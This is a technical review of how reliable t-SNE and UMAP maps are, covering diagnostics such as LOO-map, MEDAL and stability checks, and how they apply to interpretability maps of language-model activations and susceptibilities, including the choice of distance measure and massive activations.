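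Liu and colleagues mapped 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds, then moved an extra point in a straight line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Near the halfway point, a step of 1% of the distance made its dot jump from one cluster to the other. The map therefore hides ambiguity by placing vectors that belong equally to both clouds firmly in one cluster. The paper calls this an *overconfidence-inducing* discontinuity. A very low perplexity causes a *fracture-inducing* discontinuity, in which the mismatch has many small dips across the map and dots get stuck in them, forming false clumps.

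Each type has its own score:

- The *perturbation score* detects overconfidence. The program shifts a vector by a chosen length, both ways along each of the data's three main directions of spread, and records the farthest that its dot moves.
- The *singularity score* detects fractures. It is 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the mismatch curves around the dot. If the curvature in the flattest direction is a hundredth as large at one dot as at another, a similar small push moves the first dot about a hundred times as far.

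Neither score has a null distribution or a fixed threshold, so users compare the scores of points within the same map. To choose the perplexity, Liu and colleagues average the highest 5% of singularity scores at each setting and recommend a value near the elbow, where this average stops falling quickly.

The perturbation score was tested on 2,000 ordinary images mixed with 1,000 pictures of textures, represented by vectors from an image classifier that had not been trained on textures. t-SNE drew some of the textures inside clusters of deer, trucks and cars. In these clusters, a texture had a higher perturbation score than an ordinary image about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is therefore useful for deciding which dots to inspect, but too unreliable for removing dots automatically.

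The method assumes that one extra point barely changes the rest of the map. In tests with 1,000 to 5,000 points, adding a point and running t-SNE again changed the layout by 3% to 7% of its overall size. But the second run started from the first map, which makes a small change more likely. The assumption can fail badly when distances are nearly equal. In an example from Bergam and colleagues, a single central point destroyed the separation between two clusters.

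Computing time is another limit. An exact perturbation score took 35 seconds per point on a laptop, or about two days for 5,000 images. Approximating the score and checking only points at the edges of clusters cut the average to 0.47 seconds per point. Singularity scores for all 5,000 images took 16 seconds, but the time grows with the square of the number of points, so 500,000 would take about 44 hours.

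### MEDAL

Chang, Zikry and Allen (2026), in *MEDAL*, ask how much of each original vector someone could recover from its position on the map. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set some of the data aside and map the rest with any method.
2. Train one neural network to place each vector at its dot and a second to reconstruct the vector from the dot.
3. Discard the result unless the first network reproduces the map almost exactly. With the map scaled so that dots are typically 1 from its centre, the typical error must be no more than 0.003.
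4. Pass the held-out vectors through both networks and measure the squared distance between each vector and its reconstruction.

When the map came from PCA and both networks were linear, the error matched PCA's reconstruction error, as expected. On MNIST, the digits with large errors tended to be ambiguous or badly written.

A large error doesn't necessarily mean that the map has misplaced a point, though. Suppose a map draws each of two clusters as a single spot, and one cluster is ten times as wide as the other. The best possible reconstruction of each point is then its cluster's average vector. If points in the narrow cluster are typically 1 away from their average, the squared error is about 1 there and about 100 in the wide cluster, even though the map has lost all the detail in both. Comparing the errors with local radii would help to separate loose clusters from badly drawn ones.

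This affects the paper's main biological result. In the Hydra data, the same few cell types had large errors on several maps, including UMAP and t-SNE at very different perplexities. Chang and colleagues take this as a stable sign of distortion, but cell types with unusually varied gene activity would produce the same pattern. scDEED partly supports their interpretation, because it also flagged many stinging cells and male germline cells, two of the types with large errors.

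According to the paper, MEDAL inherits the faults of the map. If a map shows a gap that isn't in the data, the first network learns to reproduce it. The error is also specific to the networks, so comparisons between maps must use the same network design.

### Where the diagnostics disagree

Liu and colleagues compared several diagnostics on one map with a known fault. They sampled 1,000 points from a Swiss roll, and t-SNE broke the continuous sheet into two pieces. Perturbation scores were high exactly along the break. EMBEDR and scDEED rated most of the map unreliable and didn't locate the break. DynamicViz, a program that maps many random resamples and measures how much distances to neighbours vary, flagged the area around the break but also both ends of the roll. The example suits the perturbation score, which is designed to detect breaks, while EMBEDR and scDEED measure how well the map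 preserves each point's neighbourhood.

Researchers also use these diagnostics to choose a map's settings, but the diagnostics disagree widely on which to choose. Chang and colleagues ran all four on the Hydra cells and on 10,000 MNIST digits. Their LOO-map results use only the singularity score, and the software doesn't support UMAP.

| Data and setting | LOO-map | EMBEDR | scDEED | MEDAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
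| MNIST, t-SNE perplexity | 5 | 5 | 341 | 793 |
| MNIST, UMAP neighbours | – | 499 | 499 | 35 |
| Hydra, t-SNE perplexity | 5 | 4,999 | 4,999 | 499 |
| Hydra, UMAP neighbours | – | 271 | 2,000 | 271 |

For the same digits, EMBEDR chose the smallest neighbourhood available for t-SNE and the largest for UMAP. EMBEDR's t-SNE map had a higher local continuity meta-criterion than MEDAL's (0.425 compared with 0.383, averaged over k from 5 to 50), but MEDAL's map put more random triples of points in the correct order (68% compared with 65%). Neighbour scores alone are therefore not enough to tell which map is better. With UMAP, MEDAL's choice scored higher on both measures.

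Some of the disagreement comes from how the comparison was set up. scDEED received only six principal components of the digits and four of the Hydra data. With the same diagnostic, Xia and colleagues had chosen a perplexity of 230 for Hydra, about a twentieth of the 4,999 in the table. The perplexity of 5 selected with the singularity score is also surprising, since Liu and colleagues got 25 for a set of 421 cells and 95 for another of 3,618. Each diagnostic also used its own version of t-SNE, so even the two maps with a perplexity of 5 were different. When Chang and colleagues kept the maps fixed and changed only scDEED's random seed, the selected setting changed.

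None of these numbers should be treated as the correct perplexity. The diagnostics seem more useful for finding places to inspect on an existing map than for choosing a perplexity. Choosing the setting with the fewest flags and then citing the low count as evidence would be another case of scoring a method on its own target.

### Stability checks

A simpler approach is to draw the map several times and see what changes. Using new random seeds tests whether a pattern depends on the layout program's randomness, and resampling the data tests whether it depends on a few particular points.

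Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, combine these checks. They change the data by resampling points, duplicating outliers or adding noise. For each type and strength of change, they make ten altered datasets and map each one, using five seeds for t-SNE and UMAP. They then compare each map with the altered dataset it was made from, using trustworthiness, continuity and other scores. Because averages can hide local problems, they also plot the 10% of points whose scores vary most.

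t-SNE usually scored higher than UMAP but could still be fragile. On 6,188 worm cells, t-SNE drew clear paths of cell development. After the addition of a little noise, the paths were less distinct and some collapsed towards the centre. On a set of blood cells, duplicating 2% of the points, mostly outliers, changed the shape of one of the two main clusters.

A fragile pattern can still be real. A PCA map of the worm cells showed several known paths of neuron development, but duplicating just 1% of the points left only one clearly visible. A multidimensional scaling map showed mainly one path at first and several after 10% of the points were duplicated. Hasan and colleagues set no general threshold for how much change is too much, and they don't treat stability as proof that a pattern is correct.

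Artefacts can also be stable. Suppose the data points lie on a hollow shell, shaped like a flattened egg, that is 3 units long, 2 wide and 1 thick. A two-dimensional PCA map drops the thin direction and lays the top surface over the bottom one. PCA has no random seed, and any large resample gives nearly the same map. Each time, about half the neighbours of any point near the middle of the map belong to the opposite surface.

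A neighbour score would at least detect the flattened shell. However, UMAP tends to draw narrow and wide clusters at the same size, and both kinds of check can miss this error. Repeating the map with new seeds or resampled data measures how much it varies, but every repeat can show the same false sizes, and trustworthiness can stay high throughout.

### Returning to the original vectors

A flag is a reason to look at the original vectors, as Xia and colleagues did when they compared gene activity in the two neuron clusters. If a map splits a group, the simplest check is to take points on one side of the gap and see whether many of their nearest neighbours in the original representation are on the other side. If it merges two groups, we can compare the original distances within and between them. With a language model, it also helps to read the passages behind the points. Areas without flags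 need the same checks if an important claim depends on them, because every diagnostic misses some kinds of error.

Gamage, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Lying to Me*, show how to view a map inside the original space. Their program covers the map with hexagons, averages the original vectors of the points in each hexagon, and joins neighbouring averages into a mesh. It then shows the mesh with the data in a *tour*, an animation of linear projections from many angles. The program also computes a residual for each point, which is the distance from its original vector to its hexagon's average. The paper reports that analysts tend to pick maps with large gaps between clusters, but that a tour of the data almost always shows no large gaps, and often no such clusters.

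A tour is harder to use with 768 coordinates, because a film can show only a tiny fraction of the possible views. Two suspicious clusters can be checked more directly by projecting their vectors onto the line between the clusters' averages, but this can itself create a gap. Suppose 500 vectors vary equally and independently in 768 directions, with no groups. If we divide them at random into two sets of 250, the sets will appear about 2.5 standard deviations apart along the line between their averages. Using half the vectors to find the line and projecting only the other half avoids this artificial separation. Even then, the evidence for separate clusters is an empty stretch between the projected points, not just a difference in averages, which cutting one continuous cloud in two would also produce.

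## How have maps of language models been checked?

In the first of a series of studies on small language models, Wang and colleagues identified structures on a map and checked some of them numerically against the original vectors. A later study in the series found its clusters without using a map.

### What the vectors measure

The model in the first study has 3 million parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads. Each token in its context gets a number for each head, called a susceptibility. To calculate it, a program makes many small random changes to that head's weights only. After each change, it records the rise in the model's overall error, then subtracts this from the rise in error on the token. The susceptibility is the negative covariance between the overall rise and this difference.

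Suppose three changes to a head raise the overall error by 0, 1 and 2, and a token's error by 0, 3 and 6. The token's error then rises by 0, 2 and 4 more than the overall error. The covariance of this extra error with the overall error is 1.33, so the susceptibility is −1.33. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, because damaging the head harms this prediction more than most. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely. Two tokens are close together in the representation if all 16 heads affect them in similar ways.

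Wang and colleagues took 260,000 tokens, 20,000 from each of 13 text collections, including computer code, court opinions and emails. They rescaled each coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 and ran UMAP with 45 neighbours. The map has three dimensions, and the published pictures are two-dimensional views of it.

### The rainbow serpent

The map looks like a long, striped body when coloured by type of token, and Wang and colleagues call it the rainbow serpent. Word endings form a stripe along its back, and *induction patterns* lie along its belly. An induction pattern is a pair of tokens, such as "the cat", that appears for a second time in the same text. Language models are known to develop a group of heads, the induction circuit, that uses the first occurrence to predict the second. The body thickens and the stripes appear as this circuit forms, across maps drawn at four points in training.

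The maps also showed a new structure, a "spacing fin" of tokens for spaces and line breaks that sticks out from the body. Tokens farther out on the fin tend to have more spacing tokens before them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to count spacing tokens.

The paper warns that UMAP doesn't preserve global structure and draws data as roughly evenly dense even when it isn't. It therefore relies on large patterns that depend on which points are near each other in both the map and the representation, and expresses confidence that these patterns are not illusions. This argument assumes that the map preserves neighbours, but the paper reports no neighbour overlap, trustworthiness or density correlation, and no follow-up seems to have supplied these scores.

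The assumption needs to be checked by measurement, since UMAP kept only about 7% of the ten nearest neighbours of the MS MARCO text embeddings. Having only 16 coordinates may help preserve neighbours, but UMAP kept only 11% of the 15 nearest neighbours of the bone marrow cells, which have eight coordinates. The cell maps show that large groups can survive such losses, so a low overlap wouldn't disprove the stripes.

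### Checks on the serpent

Wang and colleagues redrew the map with numbers of neighbours from 15 (0.006% of the data) up to the equivalent of about 8,000 (3%). For the highest setting, they used 1,000 neighbours on an eighth of the data. They dismissed any pattern that didn't appear on every map. This unusually wide range guards well against the false clumps that a low setting can produce. They also varied the minimum distance from 0 to 0.5 and saw little change. However, they judged these maps by eye, and an error that UMAP makes at every setting would pass the test.

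In the comparison with PCA, the first principal component held 95.2% of the variance and the second 2.6%, so the data are about six times as spread out along the first direction as along the second. Wang and colleagues added artificial points along each direction to see where it runs on the map. The first runs from the serpent's tail to its head, and the second from its belly to its back. The serpent's long shape is therefore in the data, although UMAP may exaggerate how thin it is.

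The spacing fin doesn't appear in a PCA plot of the first three components, where its tokens form a dense cluster in the middle of the serpent's head. Wang and colleagues infer that the fin is set apart by the fourth and later components, which together account for only 1.6% of the variance. The fin could still be real, because a group can differ consistently from its neighbours in a direction where the data as a whole vary little. But its size on the map doesn't show how large that difference is.

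The two pictures also show different densities, with the same tokens forming a tight cluster in one and a broad fin in the other. The PCA plot isn't enough to tell which is right, because leaving out directions can make points look closer together than they are.

Averaging the original vectors gives better evidence for the fin. Among about 42,000 spacing tokens, the average susceptibilities shift as the number of preceding spacing tokens rises from 1 to 80. This confirms that the vectors carry information about the count, but it does not confirm that the tokens form a separate group.

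The clearest numerical check concerns the thickening, and no part of it depends on UMAP. Wang and colleagues calculated how much of the variance among the induction tokens alone lies along the second principal component. This share rose from 2.3% at training step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500. Histograms of the tokens' positions also show the induction tokens moving outwards along this component relative to other tokens, which suggests that the share did not rise only because the spread in other directions shrank.

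Finally, they trained three more models with the same design but different random starting weights and a different order of training text. The maps of all four models have a similar body, similar stripes and a fin. This is a stronger test than redrawing one model's map, because it uses new models. The average vectors for each type of token also followed similar curves over training. But UMAP drew all four maps, so the maps could share its systematic errors, such as making everything look equally dense.

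The fin's tokens broke away from the body during training in the first two models, but not in the other two. In the first model, they later rejoined it. Wang and colleagues note that the gap in the first model remained when they raised the number of neighbours from 45 to 125, a much narrower range than in their main sweep. UMAP often exaggerates gaps, so the detachment is among their least certain observations.

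### Removing the fin and growing a new one

If the fin reflects something the model learned from its training text, changing the text should change the fin. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) replaced runs of spaces with single spaces and trained the model again. On the new map, the tokens that had formed the fin were spread out towards the tail.

The maps of the old and new models used the same kind of text, so the difference between them comes from the models. The original vectors also support this difference. Spacing tokens had the largest change in average susceptibilities of any token type, although numbers also changed somewhat.

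Wang and Murfet then tried to create a new fin by replacing about half of the closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of 1 to 50 brackets and retraining the model. The new map had a fin at the serpent's head, with its tokens ordered by how many brackets came before them. However, they mapped the new model using the altered text and the original model using the original text. This weakens the evidence that retraining produced the fin, because long runs of brackets might have formed one in the original model too. Mapping the original model on the altered text would settle this.

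In a third experiment, Wang and Murfet used a numerical measure rather than a fin in the map. They multiplied the weight of the tokens most typical of induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4 during training, then calculated the share of variance along the second principal component.

| Weight on induction tokens | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98% |
| 1 (normal training) | 2.96% |
| 2 | 2.88% |
| 4 | 2.16% |

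Removing the induction tokens cut the share by two-thirds, as expected if the component reflects the induction circuit. Giving those tokens extra weight didn't raise the share, so it seems to indicate whether the circuit formed rather than how strongly the training encouraged it. Small differences in the share may mean little, since the first paper gives 2.62% for the original model and the second gives 2.24%.

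### Clusters without a map

*Towards Spectroscopy* applies the same approach to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, but relies much less on the map. The paper calls UMAP "purely illustrative" and bases no claim solely on the picture. It finds its 510 clusters in the original 32-dimensional vectors.

The clustering program links each of the 780,000 token sequences to its 45 nearest neighbours and searches for groups with few links to the outside. It measures this by *conductance*, the total weight of the links that leave a group divided by the total weight of all links at the group's points. If the group makes up more than half the graph, the program divides by the total for the remaining points instead. For example, if the links at a small group's points have a total weight of 200 and those leaving the group have a total weight of 10, the conductance is 0.05. A small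 group of randomly chosen points has a conductance close to 1, because nearly all its links lead outside the group.

The program finds groups one at a time:

1. Pick a random starting point that no earlier step has removed.
2. Follow a random walk along the links, with a 0.1% chance at each step of jumping back to the start. Rank the other points by how often the walk visits them.
3. Go down the ranking and stop where the points so far have the lowest conductance.
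4. If this group includes more than 99% of the ranked points, treat it as part of the main body and remove all of them from the list of starting points. If it has fewer than 20 points, remove only the starting point. Otherwise, record it as a cluster and remove its points.
5. Repeat until fewer than 0.1% of the points remain.

The clustering method avoids errors in UMAP's layout, such as false gaps, but shares some features of its neighbour graph. The weight of a link is exp(−d²/(σ₁σ₂)), where d is the distance between two points and σ₁ and σ₂ are their distances to their own 45th neighbours. As in UMAP, stretching a region leaves its weights unchanged, so the clustering discards relative density. A low conductance therefore doesn't mean that a cluster is dense.

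The map and the clusters are also based on different distances. Before clustering, but not before mapping, the researchers subtracted each vector's average coordinate. This removes most of the variation along the first principal component, which accounts for 71% of the variance. A cluster could therefore look scattered on the map even if UMAP introduced no distortion.

### Are the clusters meaningful?

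Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks that mean multiplication are in different clusters from those that mark italics, and opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Other clusters group different tokens that have the same role, such as the letters h, u, y, o and w used as variables after a multiplication sign. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described more than 90% of their members.

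To test whether the clusters were specific to one small model, the researchers calculated vectors for the same token sequences in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They built a new neighbour graph for each model and measured the conductance of the original clusters. Conductance was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random groups.

Random groups are an easy baseline to beat because many clusters consist largely of one token, such as a comma or a bracket, and any representation that keeps identical tokens together would give those clusters a low conductance. A stricter baseline would use random groups of the same token, such as 200 commas drawn from all the commas. If the clusters had lower conductance than these groups, that would show that the larger models also distinguish between different uses of the comma.

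Another control added plain Gaussian noise to the weights instead of the usual random changes, which tend to do little harm to the model. The clustering program found only 288 clusters in the resulting vectors and no longer separated opening quotation marks from closing ones. Much of the structure therefore depends on how the susceptibilities are measured, not only on the text or the clustering program.

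The number of clusters is harder to interpret. The program found between 241 and 358 clusters when applied directly to the larger models. The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the drop, including noisier distances in higher dimensions, so the lower count doesn't show that larger models recognise fewer patterns.

### Comparison with sparse-autoencoder features

The same paper checks the clusters against the features of sparse autoencoders, which come from a model's activations rather than its susceptibilities. No suitable autoencoders existed for Pythia-14M, so the researchers used ones for the larger Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features in each of three layers.

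The check used up to 30 passages from each cluster, each with 60 tokens of text around the token of interest. A feature counted as active in a passage if its value there was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth for that stretch of text. A feature matched a cluster if it was active in at least 80% of the cluster's sampled passages. By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters had a match. For example, one feature was active in 90% of the passages in a cluster of "True" and "False" answers to mathematics problems, but in only 0.2% of passages from other clusters.

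Nearly all the matching features were active in less than 5% of passages from randomly chosen other clusters, so they weren't active everywhere. But most of those clusters involve different tokens from the matched cluster. A feature that responds to every opening bracket could match both the cluster for function calls and the cluster for multiple-choice options, and still rarely be active in other clusters. The matches are good evidence that both methods identify the same broad kinds of token, but weaker evidence that they make the same finer distinctions.

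Researchers also map the features themselves. *Interesting examples*, an undated web page of observations from susceptibility maps, compares several clusters with features from a one-layer model. It notes that some features for the beginnings of sentences lie near one another on a published UMAP map. Anyone with the feature directions can find a feature's nearest neighbours exactly, without the map, by calculating the angles between the directions.

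The page also says that tab characters seem "more diffuse" in the largest Pythia model, as do multiplication signs in the models with more than 70 million parameters. These are claims about density, which UMAP largely discards. Someone could test the claim about tabs by comparing the local radii of the tab vectors with the typical radius in the same model. Comparing raw radii between models would be misleading, because distances tend to grow with the number of coordinates, which ranges from 32 in the smallest model to 410 in the largest.

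The double spaces between multiple-choice options form no clear group on the 70-million-parameter model's map, so the page suggests that the model doesn't "know" about them. Measuring the model's error when it predicts those spaces would test this more directly.

### A case with known answers

Nobody has a complete list of the structures inside a language model, so even a careful check leaves some doubt about what a cluster means. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, avoided this problem by studying machines simple enough to understand completely. Each machine reads a string of symbols, moves between a few internal states and accepts or rejects the string. The study covered 38,019 machines that, in 28 tests, correctly accept strings containing an A or a 0. Each machine's susceptibilities form a table of 420 numbers.

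In some machines, the accepted and rejected strings pass through completely separate intermediate states. On a UMAP map, these *path-separable* machines form a large group of their own. Snikkers and colleagues note that UMAP maps often contain misleading artefacts, so they used PCA and linear classifiers to test which clusters were real. The classifiers could predict from the original numbers how much the two sets of paths overlap, and this overlap correlated with the first principal component at −0.97.

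A linear classifier's success, like a difference in averages, shows that the vectors contain a distinction, but not that there is a gap between the groups. The PCA plot gives some evidence of a gap, because the path-separable machines form a distinct cluster there too.

A third, even stronger check uses matrix rank. Snikkers and colleagues proved that in a path-separable machine, two blocks of the table have a rank of at most 2, so every row in a block is a combination of the same two rows. They then calculated the ranks for all 38,019 machines, and the machines with low ranks were exactly the path-separable ones. The ranks came from the susceptibilities, and the path-separable labels came from following the machines' steps, so neither used the map.

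The evidence for the finer clusters is weaker. Snikkers and colleagues found rules to describe them by trial and error, colouring the map by different rules and looking for colours that matched the groups. The rules are true of the machines, but their match to the clusters was judged mostly by eye.

### A map chosen by its trustworthiness

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used a neighbour score, trustworthiness, to choose maps of emotional content at every layer of Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. For each layer, the researchers ran UMAP with 3 to 12 neighbours and kept the map with the highest trustworthiness, measured against the original distances.

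Choosing the best of ten maps this way doesn't show that it is good. All ten settings are also below UMAP's default of 15, in the range where chance patterns can look like real structure.

The stronger evidence comes from comparing the maps with ANEW, a set of human ratings of the emotional qualities of English words. The match was significant (p < 0.05) in 34 of LLaMA's 80 layers, 10 of Mistral's 32 and 41 of Gemma's 42. Chance alone would produce about four, two and two matches. Positive, neutral and negative content also formed fairly coherent groups on the maps, in line with the results of multidimensional scaling.

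### Claims that still rest on the picture

The table separates what these studies measured in the original vectors from what they only saw on a map.

| Pattern | Measured in the original vectors | Seen only on a map |
|---|---|---|
| Serpent's body | Most variance lies along one direction | How thin the body is |
| Induction tokens | They spread out along a second direction during training | How sharp the stripe's edges are |
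| Spacing tokens | Average vectors shift with the number of preceding spacing tokens | The fin's size, detachment and reattachment |
| Pythia-14M clusters | Few links lead out of each cluster | The clusters' positions and shapes |
| Tabs and multiplication signs in larger models | Nothing | How diffuse they are |
| Path-separable machines | Classifiers and ranks identify them | How well the rules fit the finer clusters |

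The measured claims are mostly about which tokens belong together and how their vectors change, while the untested ones are mostly about gaps, sizes and density, which UMAP is known to distort. Existing methods could test many of the untested claims. For example, the conductance of the fin's tokens at several points in training would show whether they actually separated from the rest, and their local radii would show whether the fin is as spread out as it looks.

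## What does a good score show about the model?

A map that kept every neighbour and every density ratio would be an accurate picture of one set of vectors. Suppose such a map places French and English news stories about the same events side by side, and someone concludes that the model processes a story's meaning in the same way in both languages. That conclusion depends on five claims:

1. The map matches the sampled vectors.
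2. The chosen distance captures the kind of similarity that matters.
3. The sample is typical of the inputs that the conclusion covers.
4. The vectors capture what the model encodes about those inputs.
5. The model uses the arrangement of the vectors to produce its output.

Neighbour and density scores test only the first claim. They compare the map with the distances between the sampled vectors, but don't test whether those distances are correct. A map can score almost perfectly even if all the other claims are false.

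### How one coordinate can choose the neighbours

Suppose three passages have the vectors A = (100, 1, 0), B = (110, 1, 0) and C = (101, 0, 1), where the last two coordinates encode topic and the first is unrelated to it. A and B share a topic, and C has a different one. A's nearest neighbour is still C, at a Euclidean distance of about 1.73, because the first coordinate alone puts B at a distance of 10.

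Researchers can deal with this in several ways. They can use cosine distance, which ignores vector length. They can *centre* the data by subtracting the average vector from every vector. Or they can *standardise* it by centring it and then dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally. The table shows the results when these three vectors are the whole dataset.

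| Preprocessing | Distance | A to B | A to C | Nearest to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Euclidean | 10 | 1.73 | C |
| None | Cosine | 0.0000004 | 0.0001 | B |
| Centred | Euclidean | 10 | 1.73 | C |
| Centred | Cosine | 1.98 | 0.11 | C |
| Standardised | Euclidean | 2.22 | 3.01 | B |
| Standardised | Cosine | 1.07 | 1.56 | B |

Cosine distance finds the right neighbour without any preprocessing, but the vectors all point in almost the same direction, so a tiny error could change the result. Centring moves every vector by the same amount, so it leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, but it changes cosine distances because it moves the origin to the middle of the data. A and B are then on opposite sides of the origin along the first coordinate and seem to point in opposite directions.

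A map with A beside C and a map with A beside B could both have perfect neighbour scores if each is scored against its own reference distance. Standardising gives the better answer here only because the question is about topic. It can also make the answer worse, because it gives a coordinate that contains only faint noise as much weight as one that encodes the topic.

### Outlier coordinates in language models

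Real activations often contain coordinates like the first one in this example. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined token vectors from four language models with 768 coordinates per layer. In the next-to-last layer of one model, XLNet, one coordinate accounted for 99.6% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In the same layer of BERT, removing one coordinate left similarities that explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones. Euclidean distance had similar problems, but the earlier layers were mostly unaffected.

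The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. Standardising the coordinates also made cosine similarity agree better with human judgements of which words are similar.

Researchers call extreme values of this kind *massive activations*. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every model examined so far has a few coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These values occur mainly at one token position, often the start of the text, and barely change between inputs. On a map of tokens from many positions, the tokens at that position could therefore form a cluster far from the rest, regardless of what the tokens are. This cluster would reflect a real difference in the representations, but one caused by position rather than meaning.

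Switching to another layer may not help. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that massive activations typically appear in early layers of language models and persist in later ones. They are also hard to remove by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate channel for their answers, and the outliers formed again inside that channel. However, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a model with 1.4 billion parameters that lacked the usual outliers because its developers used a different training algorithm. It also notes that removing massive activations can make a model worse, so a coordinate that interferes with measuring similarity can still be important to the model.

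### Choosing the reference distance

Some models need correction much more than others. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models, using seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs. In ten of the models, the variance was spread fairly evenly, and the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the labels by only 0.001 on average. In the other nine, a few directions dominated, and the best alternative improved the correlation by 0.055. The measures that did well on these nine use the rank order of the coordinates or add up absolute differences, so one huge coordinate has less influence.

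GPT-2 was the most extreme case. One coordinate held 41% of its variance, and two random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

Parupudi removed the top ten principal components from each model's vectors to test whether the dominant directions were the cause. In the nine uneven models, cosine's average correlation with the labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and its disadvantage nearly disappeared. Removing ten random directions had little effect. In the ten even models, removing the top components slightly lowered the correlation, because they contained useful information.

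Most of the models trained to produce text embeddings were in the even group, and most plain language models were in the uneven one. Both types had exceptions, so measuring the vectors is safer than relying on the type of model. A quick check is to calculate the most variable coordinate's share of the total variance. Parupudi treats a share above 1% as uneven. If 768 coordinates were equally variable, each would have a share of 0.13%.

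Directions that are not extreme can also hide a pattern. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for parallel relationships in a small Gemma model, such as the step from Austria to Vienna and the step from Switzerland to Bern. A direction that mostly encoded word length hid the pattern, since "Switzerland" is much longer than the other names. The pattern became much clearer once they kept only the directions that best separated known types of relationship. Because this method uses labels, it can also exaggerate a pattern, so a fair test would use word pairs that were not used to choose the directions.

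Euclidean distance can mislead over long ranges even when the coordinates are suitable. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted curves through the average activations for different answers in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared distances between activations with distances between the model's output probabilities. For questions about people's ages, the correlation was 0.999 when they measured along the curve and 0.36 in a straight line. For months, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53. Straight-line distance and distance along the curve nearly agree over short ranges, so the problem affects a map's broad layout more than its nearest neighbours.

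Different networks may also agree more on which items are neighbours than on how far apart they are. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared networks that process different kinds of data, such as images and text. After correction for chance, the networks still agreed significantly on which items are near neighbours, but not on the local distances between them. A claim about density therefore seems less likely than a claim about neighbours to hold for another model.

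Before drawing a map, researchers can check how much their choice of distance matters. They can find each point's ten nearest neighbours in the raw vectors and in the standardised ones, then calculate the overlap between the two lists. If the overlap is only 30%, the two distances give quite different neighbours, and researchers need a reason for preferring one distance to support any conclusion.

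### Noise in the vectors

Some vectors are imperfect measurements. A model's activations are usually almost the same each time it reads the same text, but susceptibilities are estimates based on a limited number of random changes to the weights, so they vary somewhat between runs.

Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates adds 2dσ² to the average squared distance between two vectors. With 16 coordinates and σ = 0.5, this is 8. Two tokens with identical true vectors would appear about 2.8 apart, and two tokens that are truly 2 apart would appear about 3.5 apart. The noise hides much of the difference between the pairs. A group with noisier measurements than another will also look sparser, and a map that shows this difference accurately will get a good density score.

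Lin and Fukuyama's results suggest that noise does more harm in some datasets than in others. It made a large difference to the best perplexity for their interlocked circles. But for seven noisy clusters in 60 dimensions, the best perplexity was 55 when maps were scored against the noisy data and 60 when they were scored against the true signal, and both maps roughly preserved the clusters.

Repeating the measurement shows how serious the noise is. For susceptibilities, researchers could split the random weight changes into two halves, calculate each token's vector from each half, and compare its ten nearest neighbours in the two sets. If only 40% of the neighbours match, many of those kept by a map that preserves 80% of one set's neighbours will be absent from the other set. Vectors calculated from all the weight changes should be more stable than those from either half.

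### What the vectors make visible

The sample determines which neighbours are possible. If it contains only one French story, that story's nearest neighbour must be in another language, however the model represents French. The mix of inputs also affects density, as with the passages of code and news.

Even a good sample may hide something the model encodes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify inputs by two features, one simple and one complex. It classified new inputs perfectly by both, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complex one only about 5%. The leading principal components showed clear clusters for the simple feature and little sign of the complex one.

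The average squared distance between two random vectors is twice their total variance, so a feature with 5% of the variance accounts for about 5% of the average squared distance and has little influence on which points are neighbours. A map of this layer could preserve every neighbour and still leave out half of what the network had learned.

Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning, since it shrank when the network learned the complex feature first. The space a feature takes up on a map is therefore a poor guide to its importance to the model. Researchers who suspect a hidden feature can train a classifier to predict it from the vectors, but they need to know which feature to look for.

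### Maps of untrained networks

A network with random weights can also produce a map with clear clusters and high scores, because random projections roughly preserve distances. If we multiply vectors by a matrix with m rows of independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1/m, the squared distance between two vectors stays the same on average, with a standard deviation of √(2/m) times the original value. With 768 rows, this is about 5%.

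*Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) extends the argument to networks with many layers. It proves that they preserve the structure of the distances well enough to recover the original data from the output, although each layer shrinks some distances more than others. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, argue that the paper is wrong about which distances shrink most but agree that random projections preserve distances with high probability.

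An untrained language model gives every comma the same starting vector. Its layers mix in information from the surrounding text, but the vectors for commas are still likely to resemble one another. A map of these vectors can therefore show clusters of commas, brackets and digits. A high score for this map is correct because the clusters exist in the vectors, even though the model has learned nothing.

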